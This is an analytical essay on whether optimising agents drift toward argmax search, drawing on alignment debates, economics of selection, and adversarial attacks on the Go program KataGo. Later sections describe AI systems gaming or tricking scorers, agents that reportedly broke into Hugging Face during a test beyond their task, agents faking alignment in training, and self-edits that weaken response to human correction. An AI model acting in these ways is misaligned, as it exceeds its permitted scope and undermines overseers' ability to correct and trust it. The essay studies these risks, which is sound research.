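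Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that a satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. He compared two successors with the same utility function U. Whenever they choose differently, the maximiser chooses the option with the higher expected utility, so

E[U if the successor maximises] ≥ E[U if the successor satisfices]

If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also get there by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. This is less work when the strategy is complicated and the self-modification is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their design rules out every variant of this self-modification.

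He allowed one exception to the inequality, for cases where other agents might punish an agent for being a maximiser. Turner's argument implies a second, because the inequality holds for a successor that knows the expected utility of each option, and a real successor has only estimates. Turner's diamond-making agent expects an exhaustive search to fool it, so for that agent the inequality is reversed.

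The Arbital article *Other-izing* makes a more modest claim, which follows from the satisficer's rule alone. A satisficer that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 will approve of becoming a maximiser if it expects the maximiser to reach, say, 0.98. It will also approve of a successor that satisfices and reaches 0.95. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

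A satisficer can approve of a change without preferring it. Several people made this point to Armstrong, asking why a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold wouldn't stay as it is. It might, since its rule gives it no reason to prefer either course. Its choice may then depend on which acceptable option it finds first. This isn't very reassuring, because "take the highest" is usually easier to program than a milder rule, and otherwise about as easy.

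A satisficer may also have to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. One commenter imagined Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and is invited onto a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down, he gives her ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she has to become one before the show starts. Armstrong replied that a satisficer able to stick to a plan made before the toss wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would turn down the nine, just as a maximiser would.

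Another commenter proposed putting the limit into the utility function. A satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips accepts a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the gamble yields ten on average. If an agent's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, the same gamble is worth almost nothing to it. This agent has no reason to turn into an unlimited paperclip maximiser. But it already maximises its expected utility, and like the AI that wants one pink car, it may take extreme measures to make its nine paperclips slightly more certain.

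Arbital identifies the same instability in a meliorizer, an agent that keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. A meliorizer can approve of another meliorizer, but it may expect higher utility from a maximiser. Turner's corrected program treats plans the same way. If its sampler proposed "rewrite yourself to search every plan" and the program predicted that this would produce more diamonds, it would adopt the change, so its only protection is predicting otherwise.

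### Designs that resist the change

Armstrong later described an agent that doesn't turn itself into a maximiser, at least not directly. His doubly bounded satisficer (2017) accepts only policies whose expected utility falls between a floor and a ceiling, and becoming a maximiser would usually raise its expected utility above the ceiling.

Suppose the agent will see two payments, each drawn at random between $0 and $1, and can take one. Always taking the larger averages about $0.67, and choosing at random averages $0.50. If the average must fall between $0.52 and $0.53, neither policy is acceptable. One acceptable policy is to take the larger payment when both are above $0.50 and otherwise choose at random, which averages $0.521. Armstrong pointed out that no natural utility function would lead a maximiser to behave like this.

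However, the agent can easily get around the ceiling with a gamble. It could turn itself into a maximiser with probability one eighth and otherwise choose at random. Its rule permits this because the average is also $0.521. If outcomes are certain, the agent could also become a maximiser of a different score, which is 1 for landing between the bounds and 0 for missing them. The design shows that an agent can have a reason to reject the most obvious kind of maximising successor, though Armstrong didn't think it was useful in itself.

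A quantilizer resists in a different way, because its cap on how much more likely any plan can become also applies to plans to build a maximiser. If a person in its position would build one with probability one in a million, a 1% quantilizer will do so with probability at most one in 10,000. The bound on expected harm also covers any harm the successor does later, since that harm results from building it.

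However, the limit applies to each decision separately. If the chance of building a maximiser is one in 10,000 per decision, the chance of building at least one over 10,000 independent decisions is 63%, and the agent may not be able to undo it. The base probability might not be small either, because programmers often write code that picks the highest-scoring item. If one in a hundred ordinary solutions to a task contains such a step, and those solutions score best, a 1% quantilizer could choose from them alone. Most such steps, like finding the cheapest flight in a list, are harmless, but the quantilizer's rule doesn't distinguish them from a step that searches every plan for running a company.

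### When a self-protecting agent widens its search

Turner's agent limits its search only to get more diamonds, and it isn't a satisficer. It should therefore approve of a wider search whenever the expected gain from finding better plans exceeds the expected loss from being fooled.

To put this into numbers, suppose again that a fraction p of plans would fool the agent, so that considering n plans carries a risk of r = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Let G(n) be the average worth of the chosen plan if none of the n is adversarial, and let L be the harm done if the agent is fooled. A search of n plans is then worth

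W(n) = (1 − r) × G(n) − r × L

The agent approves of increasing the number of plans from n to N if W(N) is greater than W(n). The table uses G(n) from the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, and sets L to 10.

| Plans considered | Worth if one plan in a million is adversarial | Worth if one in 100 million is |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 2.60 | 2.72 |
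| 100,000 | 1.85 | 3.09 |
| 1,000,000 | −5.06 | 3.31 |
| 10,000,000 | −10.00 | 2.44 |

If one plan in a million is adversarial, the best of these searches covers 10,000 plans, and the agent has good reason to stop there. Now suppose it improves its evaluator so that only one plan in 100 million fools it. The best search then covers a million plans. The risk of being fooled is about 1% in both cases, because the wider search offsets the whole improvement in the evaluator.

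Higher stakes would make the agent more careful. If being fooled meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent with the original evaluator would do best to stop at a little over 200 plans, where the risk is about 0.02%.

These figures support part of the convergence claim. An agent that wants diamonds restrains itself because its evaluator is flawed, but it also has a reason to repair the flaws, and each repair removes some of the reason for restraint. If the repairs continue, the agent approaches argmax over a much better evaluator. It may never get all the way, because scoring all 1.1 trillion of the forty-step plans mentioned at the start with only a 1% risk of any failure would require an evaluator that fails on at most about one plan in 100 trillion.

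Turner anticipated a similar objection in an imagined exchange with Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who has worked closely with Yudkowsky. The imagined Soares suggests that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so an AI that keeps improving itself will bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and won't make a change if it can predict that result. The imagined Soares replies that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors.

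Turner's answer is right about an agent that predicts well. In the table, the agent that knows its p stops searching at the right point with either evaluator. But suppose it believes its new evaluator is a hundred times more reliable than the old one when it is actually no better. It will search a million plans, expecting a value of 3.31, but the search will be worth −5.06, leaving the agent worse off than if it had never tried to improve.

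Such a mistake is quite possible, because the agent has to judge the new evaluator using the old one. Wahi's system made a similar mistake when it adopted broken instructions for its AI judge. An agent does have some advantages over a human designer. It may be able to inspect its own code, run the new version beside the old one, and go back if the results get worse. But like tests of search procedures, these checks will usually miss a flaw that shows up once in a million plans.

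### Who loses in the limit

If the agent is right that it can use its evaluator to tell good plans from bad ones by its own standard, convergence towards argmax doesn't harm it. It searches widely for that reason and gets more of what it wants, whereas the argmax that Turner described at the outset is self-defeating.

The agent's designer may benefit less from a wider search than the agent does. Suppose a plan's value to the agent is its value to the designer plus a difference that reflects how their ideas of a diamond diverge. If the two parts are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the plan the agent rates highest out of a million is worth, on average, 6.88 to the agent and 3.44 to the designer. The designer still gains, but only half as much. If the differences are heavy-tailed, the designer's gain can disappear as the search gets wider, for the same reason that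 heavy-tailed errors can make selection useless. Improving the evaluator doesn't help with this, because the agent judges the improvements by its own idea of a diamond.

Self-modification could also make it harder for the designer to correct the agent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent which edits itself to do better at its task may gradually lose the ability to learn from correction, without ever trying to resist it. They imagine an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and edits its own learning rule so that corrections count for less and less. If each edit cut the weight of corrections by 10%, about 12% of it would remain after twenty edits. The agent could still look competent and keep improving at its task, while the same amount of correction would change it far less. One of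 their proposed remedies is a minimum level of learnability that no self-edit may go below.

The argument is mostly theoretical, illustrated by a small synthetic study. But if it is right, the agent could be harmed too. An agent that has edited away most of its sensitivity to mistakes can't learn from regret, as Dai does, and will go on trusting an evaluator it should have repaired.

### From many drives to one goal

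So far the agent has had something definite to count, such as diamonds. According to shard theory, a real agent is more likely to have thousands of small learned drives and no overall score. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, accepts this as a description of young minds but expects capable agents to work out what their drives are for, combine the answers into one explicit goal and pursue that instead. He calls this value compilation.

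An early version of the idea is in *broad picture of human values*, where Ruthenis describes people as planners trying to satisfy their own drives. Many of these drives are only reactions, so the planner has to interpret them. Someone afraid of spiders might treat the fear as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it, or conclude that he dislikes spiders and arrange his life to avoid them.

In *Value Formation* (2022) and the discussion that followed it, Ruthenis described how an agent could turn its reactions into goals. For example, someone camping in a forest at night hears crunching sounds and becomes alert without knowing why. Later he notices the pattern and makes it a rule to be on guard when he hears such sounds. Then he asks what the rule is for and concludes that his goal is to avoid being surprised by a predator. This goal is more useful than the original reaction because it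 also gives him reason to look out for strange smells and not to camp beside a noisy waterfall. He can compare it with other goals, such as escaping from fights he can't win, and conclude that they all serve to keep him alive. Ruthenis thinks an agent can repeat this step until it has one goal, or a short list of goals with fixed trade-offs between them.

The agent may stop caring about the drives it started with. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. The man decides that he really values high status, and would then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.

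The result can also depend on the order of events. Someone who lives where spiders are rare may enjoy pictures of spiders and facts about them, and conclude that he likes them. If he then moves somewhere full of spiders and finds that they terrify him, he might decide that he likes them from a distance. If he had met real spiders first, he might never have concluded that he liked them.

Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect agents to compile their drives into a general goal. An agent controlled by different drives at different times will work against itself and be open to sure losses. Resolving each conflict between drives as it arises is slow. A general goal also still works in unfamiliar surroundings, where nothing may trigger the old reactions.

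The essay's main critic, apparently Turner, doubted that the drives would lose control to the planner. He thought utility was more like a way to trade off ice cream against diamonds in a particular situation than something an agent tries to maximise everywhere. He also thought that the argument from capability to coherence to a utility function to argmax fails at the last step. This agrees with the earlier finding that an agent can rank all plans consistently without considering most of them.

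Ruthenis accepted that an agent might have limited goals, such as getting a thousand ice creams, and might settle for a plan that seems good enough. But he argued that a very capable agent might think of an extraordinarily effective plan with little effort, so settling for its first idea could still have extreme results. He also suspected that people settle for less than the best plan because planning is tiring, and that they would always ask for the best one if they had a magical device that answered questions.

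The point about first ideas is sound, but it concerns a different danger from errors in the evaluator. A plan that is extreme because the agent is good at thinking of plans, and not because it outscored a million others, has not been selected for those errors, so the agent is unlikely to be fooled by it. The plan might still harm the people around the agent, because an extremely effective plan for something they don't want is bad for them however the agent found it.

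### Does training build in a single goal?

In the discussion of *Value Formation*, Ruthenis dropped his view that the drives themselves would motivate compilation and came to think that training would instil it. He defended the new view in *In Defense of Wrapper Minds* (December 2022).

The title refers to a term from *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), by the blogger nostalgebraist. A wrapper-mind has one fixed goal, which all its abilities serve and nothing it learns can change. People's goals can change as their understanding grows. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of magnetic materials at thirty. A wrapper-mind would become far more intelligent than the thirty-year-old but still serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship.

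In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects capable AI systems to have this structure. An agent that already has it will resist changes to its goal, but that doesn't explain how it got the structure in the first place. As evidence against the need for it, nostalgebraist pointed to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by combining a neural network with an explicit search for winning moves. It plays well even without the search. (It plays a good deal better with it, so the example also shows what search can add.)

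Ruthenis's answer runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts an agent whenever it does badly by some reward function R.
2. If the training environment is varied enough, no fixed set of habits covers every situation, so the agent has to produce new habits as it goes.
3. Training will favour agents whose new habits serve R.
4. Any other goal will sometimes distract the agent from R and lower its reward, so training will weaken that goal.

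The end point would be an agent that pursues only R. Ruthenis expects training to push agents toward this without reaching it, producing a goal that only resembles R. His example is an AI trained to find cheese in mazes, which learned to look for something that tended to go with cheese. He thought that with enough variety in training, it would learn to look for cheese itself.

A critic objected that the argument was nearly circular, because whenever training produced an agent with a different goal, Ruthenis could say the training hadn't been varied enough. The critic also pointed out that an agent with some other goal could pursue R during training to avoid being changed, and would score just as well. Another objection was that small adjustments need not lead towards a perfect R-pursuer, even though such an agent may need no further adjustment. Even an agent that has to invent new habits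 could use its planner as a tool in unfamiliar situations, then go back to its ordinary drives.

I think these objections defeat the claim that training must produce a single goal, though varied training may well make an agent's goals more general. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become coherent, notes that people feel a strong urge to find principles behind their morals but hardly any to find them behind their taste in food. It suggests that AI systems may look for such principles much less than people do.

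Yudkowsky's defenders also make an argument that doesn't depend on training. They say an agent's goals may start out unstable, but because pursuing a goal steadily is more effective, agents will modify themselves to be steadier, or steadier agents will gain more influence. A sceptic answered that the same reasoning would imply that people are automatically strategic, which they are not, and that what an AI system learns depends enormously on its training data.

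An agent could also keep its many drives and build a maximiser to work for it. One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay thought agents would eventually do this, because managing the universe's resources in any other way would waste most of them. Someone on Turner's side doubted that an agent which searches everything for the highest score would be the best at achieving goals. As with approving a wider search, an agent with many drives should build the maximiser only if it expects the maximiser's evaluator to stay reliable under the search. It would also have to specify its drives without leaving out anything important.

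### Agents that trust themselves

Mathematicians have tried to prove that some designs would survive self-modification. Early attempts dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. These attempts ran into Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent system from proving that its own proofs can always be trusted, so such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took this further in *Understanding Trust*, asking when an agent that maximises expected utility has no wish to change its own design.

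Some maximisers would want to turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that maximises expected utility from that point on will refuse. Before the flip, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

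Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this conflict. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which means an action for every situation it could be in. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

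Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because one enormous calculation settles everything in advance. A real agent can't know exactly what its successor will do, so it has to trust the successor for more general reasons. They therefore turn to a version in which the agent chooses one action at a time.

This agent can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and has to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. So it presses red, although pressing green both times would earn $10. An agent in this position would gain by rewriting itself.

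To prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to rule out such traps and make several other assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes what the agent does in only one situation.
- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as only pretending to, if it would have acted in the new way anyway.
- The agent knows which rule it uses to make decisions, though not what it will decide.
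- It expects the option its rule picks to be worth at least as much as the best option would seem to be worth if it had worked out which one that was.

They admit that the last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Limits on computation make the assumption hard to satisfy, and they only sketch a way to do without it.

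The theorem also does not prove reflective stability, because an agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent, and then nothing stops it from making the change.

Turner's agent violates the last assumption. It expects the highest-scoring of a huge number of plans to be worth far less than the best one available. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that this agent will keep its present design, or that it will replace that design with argmax. If it learned to predict accurately how well its own choices turn out, it could satisfy the assumption, but it would then have much less reason to restrict its search.

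## Competition and selection between agents

An agent that never wants to become a maximiser could still lose out to one. Dai raised this possibility in his exchange with Turner. If one developer built an AI that used argmax or did its best to approximate it, and another built one that didn't, Dai thought the second AI would lose a fair fight, such as economic competition starting from equal abilities and resources. He therefore hoped that AI could be made safe without giving up argmax.

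Turner thought competition would instead favour agents that avoid argmax search. An argmax agent puts effort into its search, then more effort into protecting its evaluator from what the search turns up. An agent that avoids such a search can put that effort into something useful.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a developer can decline to build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans, but declining only works if planning turns out not to be very useful or if everyone else declines too. Otherwise, developers have to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the dangers. Turner replied that he did not want to give up planning, but objected to designs that need an evaluator to withstand every possible plan.

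### Equal resources

Dai and Turner can both accept that a wider search finds better plans and also more plans that fool the agent. They disagree about which effect is larger when two rivals have the same resources.

In the earlier figures for self-modifying agents, an agent that considers 10,000 plans beats one that considers a million if one plan in a million is adversarial, but loses to it if only one in 100 million is.

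Those figures assume that search takes no resources. Suppose two agents each have the resources to examine a million plans, and one plan in ten million is adversarial. The first agent uses all its resources for search and averages 2.16. The second examines only half a million plans and uses the rest of its resources to protect itself, which halves the share of plans that fool it. It averages 3.01. Halving the search only lowers the average value of the best non-adversarial plan from 3.44 to 3.34.

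This supports Turner's point about wasted effort, but the winner still picks the highest-scoring of half a million plans. Dai could fairly say that the winner is doing its best to approximate argmax. An agent that considers three plans would average only 0.60 and lose to both, unless its habits supplied much better plans than random draws. Turner thinks they would, since he expects most planning to happen before the agent compares any plans.

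The length of the competition matters too. Suppose one careful agent considers 10,000 plans in each round, ten reckless agents consider a million each, and one plan in a million is adversarial. Each reckless agent has a 37% chance of not being fooled in a given round, and when it isn't fooled, its plan is worth 3.44 on average, compared with 2.72 for the careful agent's. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten isn't fooled. So the best performer in a single round will probably be reckless, even though most of the reckless agents did terribly.

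Now suppose there are ten rounds and a single bad plan is enough to eliminate an agent. The careful agent has a 90% chance of surviving all ten rounds. The chance that at least one of the reckless agents survives is about 1 in 2,200.

A long competition therefore rewards self-protection, while a short one with many entrants rewards gambling. Some alignment theorists expect one AI system to gain a decisive lead quickly. If they are right, the competition that matters could be short.

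### As if they were maximising

Economists have debated a similar claim about firms since 1950, when Armen Alchian argued that competition could make firms look rational even if none of them were. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, even though none of them chose it for its petrol.

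Alchian's firms survive if they make a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms which happen to maximise profits will prosper and expand, while those that don't will lose resources. He concluded that economists can assume firms behave as if they were maximising profits, whatever their managers are thinking.

Friedman's argument, even if correct, is only about how firms behave. A firm might behave like a maximiser without comparing many options, because it inherited a good routine or copied a successful competitor. Such competition could favour an agent with Turner's learned habits as easily as one that searches widely.

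Tjalling Koopmans, another economist, argued that if selection is the reason to believe that firms maximise, economists should start from selection and work out what it implies instead of assuming maximisation. Economists who did this found that maximisers grow fastest and eventually dominate in a simple model where prices are fixed, every firm has the same technology and firms reinvest their earnings. But when prices or other market conditions change, a different decision rule may become the most profitable.

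Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that selection favours profit-maximising firms, as Friedman assumed, but that a market shaped by this selection still doesn't behave in the long run as the standard models of profit-maximising firms predict.

### Firms that maximise and fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied a firm that raises money from investors and has uncertain earnings. They proved that a firm which maximises the expected total of its dividends, with later dividends counting for less, will certainly fail in finite time. Many other policies also make a profit on average and attract investors, but give the firm some chance of surviving forever. If new firms are diverse enough, then after a long time nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximise profits.

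Suppose, for example, that a firm gains one unit of cash each month with probability 0.6, loses one with probability 0.4, and fails when it has none left. Its owners would rather have money now than later, so beyond some point extra cash is worth more to them as a dividend than as insurance. Their best policy is to pay out anything above a fixed reserve. If that reserve is ten units, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. Starting with a full reserve, the firm lasts about 800 months on average.

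Another firm has the same earnings but pays out one unit every ten months, half its average profit. Its reserve tends to grow, so bad runs become less dangerous, and it has a good chance of never failing.

The managers of the first firm made no mistake, since they gave the owners the most valuable stream of dividends, but competition selected for something other than the value of those dividends.

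Competition can also reward an agent for making its rivals worse off. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have market power, a firm may improve its prospects by giving up some profit if its profit-maximising rivals lose even more. He called this behaviour "spiteful".

Suppose two firms can make a product for $10 each, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number they make. If each firm makes 30, the price is $40 and each earns $900. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm makes 45 instead, the price falls to $25. That firm now earns $675, which is $225 less than before, but its rival earns only $450. If survival depends on earning more than the rival, making 45 is better than making 30.

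An AI that makes as many diamonds as it can may likewise lose to one that makes fewer but damages its rivals. Neither Turner's restraint nor a wider search for diamonds addresses this threat.

### Betting everything

Repeated betting is the clearest case of maximisers dying out. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake any share of his wealth on a bet that he wins 60% of the time. Each time, he either doubles his stake or loses it.

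A gambler who stakes a share f of his wealth multiplies his expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f each round. This is highest when f is 1, so a gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time. His expected wealth grows by 20% a round, but a single loss leaves him with nothing. After ten rounds he has 1,024 times his original wealth with probability 0.6%, and otherwise nothing.

To see how wealth typically grows, take the average of its logarithm. Wins multiply wealth by 1 + f and losses by 1 − f, so the average growth in log wealth per round is

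g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. At that stake, g is about 0.020, and wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out this method of choosing stakes in 1956. The table compares several stakes for a gambler who starts with $1.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
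|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.20 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50 | $7.50 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

The last gambler's $83 million comes entirely from the roughly one in 10^22 chance that he wins every bet. In any population of realistic size, the gamblers who stake around 20% will end up with nearly all the money.

The survivor is still a maximiser, because staking 20% maximises expected log wealth, though he may not value log wealth. An agent that cares only about the expected number of diamonds, and values each extra diamond as much as the last, should stake everything. It knowingly accepts almost certain ruin for a tiny chance of an astronomical number of diamonds. So if competition takes this form, it removes agents that maximise expected diamonds and keeps agents that act as if each doubling of their wealth were equally valuable.

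Overconfidence has a similar effect. For an even-money bet won with probability p, the best stake for growth is a fraction 2p − 1 of the agent's wealth. Suppose an agent searches through many bets, picks the one that looks best, and estimates its chance of winning at 70% when the true chance is 60%. It stakes 40% of its wealth, which then typically shrinks by about 0.2% a round. An agent that estimates the chance at 55% stakes 10% and still grows by 1.5%. Overestimates harm growth more than underestimates here, and the optimizer's curse pushes estimates up, so a competitor that searches widely without correcting its estimates can slowly lose its wealth on favourable bets.

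Selection among sensible strategies is slow, however. A gambler who stakes 20% typically takes about 136 rounds to double his wealth relative to one who stakes 10%. A restrained agent could therefore last a long time against a rival with a slightly better method.

Blume and Easley found in 1992 that if all traders in an asset market save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise expected log wealth with correct beliefs eventually hold almost all the wealth. A rational trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose to a less rational one. In the betting example, the gambler who knows the exact odds and stakes everything is ruined, while the one who wrongly believes the chance is 55% gets steadily richer.

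In 2006 the two economists reached a different result for traders who also choose how much to save. If traders can insure against every risk, total wealth is bounded and everyone is equally patient, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitude to risk. The model excludes traders who would risk ending up with nothing. Without full insurance markets, traders with worse beliefs can drive out those with better ones.

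These models support Dai in one respect, since the survivors often do maximise something. But every trader chooses from the same known list of assets, so nobody can gain by searching for more options or lose by finding one that looks better than it is. The models show that competition can reward accurate judgement and a suitable attitude to risk, but they don't show how many plans a successful competitor would consider.

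### Rivals that look for flaws

Competition also changes where adversarial inputs come from. Turner expects that an agent will rarely encounter plans that fool it unless it searches for them. But a rival has a strong reason to find such plans and present them to the agent, as confidence tricksters do to people. Dangerous plans then make up a larger share of those the agent considers than they would without rivals, so self-protection is more valuable.

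Go provides the best evidence on this. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out promising moves before choosing one. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program explores before each move. With about 64 visits, KataGo plays better than any human.

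In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. During training, the program played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its move in any position. It eventually won 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo overestimates the ring's safety until it is too late to save it. The attack still worked when KataGo used ten million visits per move, and one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer.

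The attacker is otherwise bad at Go. Amateurs can beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. Dai assumes that the better optimiser wins a fair fight, but here the outcome depends on who is playing whom.

KataGo also developed its skill through competition, playing millions of games against itself. The flaw remained, probably because a copy of KataGo can't exploit it. Selection removes only the weaknesses that an agent's actual rivals exploit.

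### Attempts to defend the Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with dangerous rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network can. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

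| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
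| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attacker in the table used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The others all used some version of the ring. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power behind the program it beat, and the one that won 42% needed 26%.

The defences worked against the attacks they were designed for. The original attacker never beat the KataGo trained on ring positions. After further training against that version, however, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this research, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into which variation a particular attacker finds.

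Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later built a network that alternates transformer layers with the kind of layer that KataGo uses. The original attacker played 720 games against this mixed network and 720 against an ordinary one, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 70.4% of games against the ordinary network and 23.9% against the mixed one, which was also the stronger player in general. But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and new attackers had defeated the earlier defences.

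David Wu, who created KataGo, described the problem as "still unsolved" in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But rings can combine with other features of a position in so many ways that KataGo will still misjudge some of them. Wu noted that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

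These results partly support Dai, because more search often protected KataGo. Increasing the search from 512 visits to 4,096 cut one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. But some attacks still worked against far deeper searches, so search alone couldn't make up for errors in evaluating rings.

These studies also show how much an agent could gain by knowing its own weaknesses. A program that knew it misjudged rings could avoid forming them, though it would play slightly worse in ordinary games. This would be the kind of reflective self-protection Turner describes, but none of the studies tested it. Tseng and colleagues suggest a related defence, in which the program keeps learning while a rival searches for an exploit. The attackers in their experiments had an advantage because they practised against a victim that never changed.

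The researchers who developed the original attack expected such flaws to be unusually hard to find in Go, since the game centres on resisting opponents. An agent in the real world faces many more kinds of attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a subjective probability of 35% that nobody will ever solve the problem, even by a modest standard that allows attackers to win somewhat better terms in a trade. In that case, even superintelligent systems might keep exploiting one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or modify themselves so that they can't attack. In the last two cases, competition would have produced the restraint.

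### Training as selection

Agents also face selection before they meet any rivals. Developers train an AI by scoring what it does and reinforcing whatever led to high scores, then keep the models that do best. The question is whether this favours agents that want the score itself, like evaluation-child, over agents that want to do the task, like value-child.

If the score is always right, training can't distinguish an agent that wants the score from one that wants to do the tasks properly. Suppose one task in 100 is impossible, but an agent can still get full marks on it by tricking the scorer. The score-seeker then averages 1 and the other agent averages 0.99. If each round of selection multiplies an agent's share of the population by its average score, score-seekers that start as one in 1,000 agents will make up half the population after about 690 rounds.

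Real training adjusts a single network gradually, so this is only an analogy. It does show that a rare fault in the scoring can matter if selection continues for long enough. It also suggests that developers can eliminate the score-seeker's advantage by finding and removing the faulty tasks, although it would still be motivated to seek a high score.

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

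This resembles Turner's prediction to Shah that an agent rewarded for high evaluator outputs would readily propose studying the evaluator. The agents also recognised that the break-in was outside their task, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain it.

The finding is weaker evidence about the agents' ultimate goals. A student who cares about history may still study the marking scheme before an exam, especially if one of the questions has no answer. METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help others, which an agent whose only goal was its own score wouldn't do.

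The incident also doesn't show that training produced the motive. METR's investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

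Even if training favours score-seekers, they need not be argmax planners that defeat themselves. Turner's original argument is about an agent whose search finds plans that fool its own judgement, but the scorer in the July incident was outside the agents. An agent could be very good at avoiding plans that fool itself and use that skill to find plans that fool its developers. Selection by an outside score would reward both abilities.

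Pressure on developers may make this harder to correct. Levine gives the example of a trading program that makes more money than human traders although its creators can't explain how. Firms that refuse to use such programs lose to firms that do. A firm under this pressure selects programs for profit without knowing whether the profit comes from good judgement, from risks that haven't yet gone wrong, or from exploiting a flaw in how the firm measures profit.
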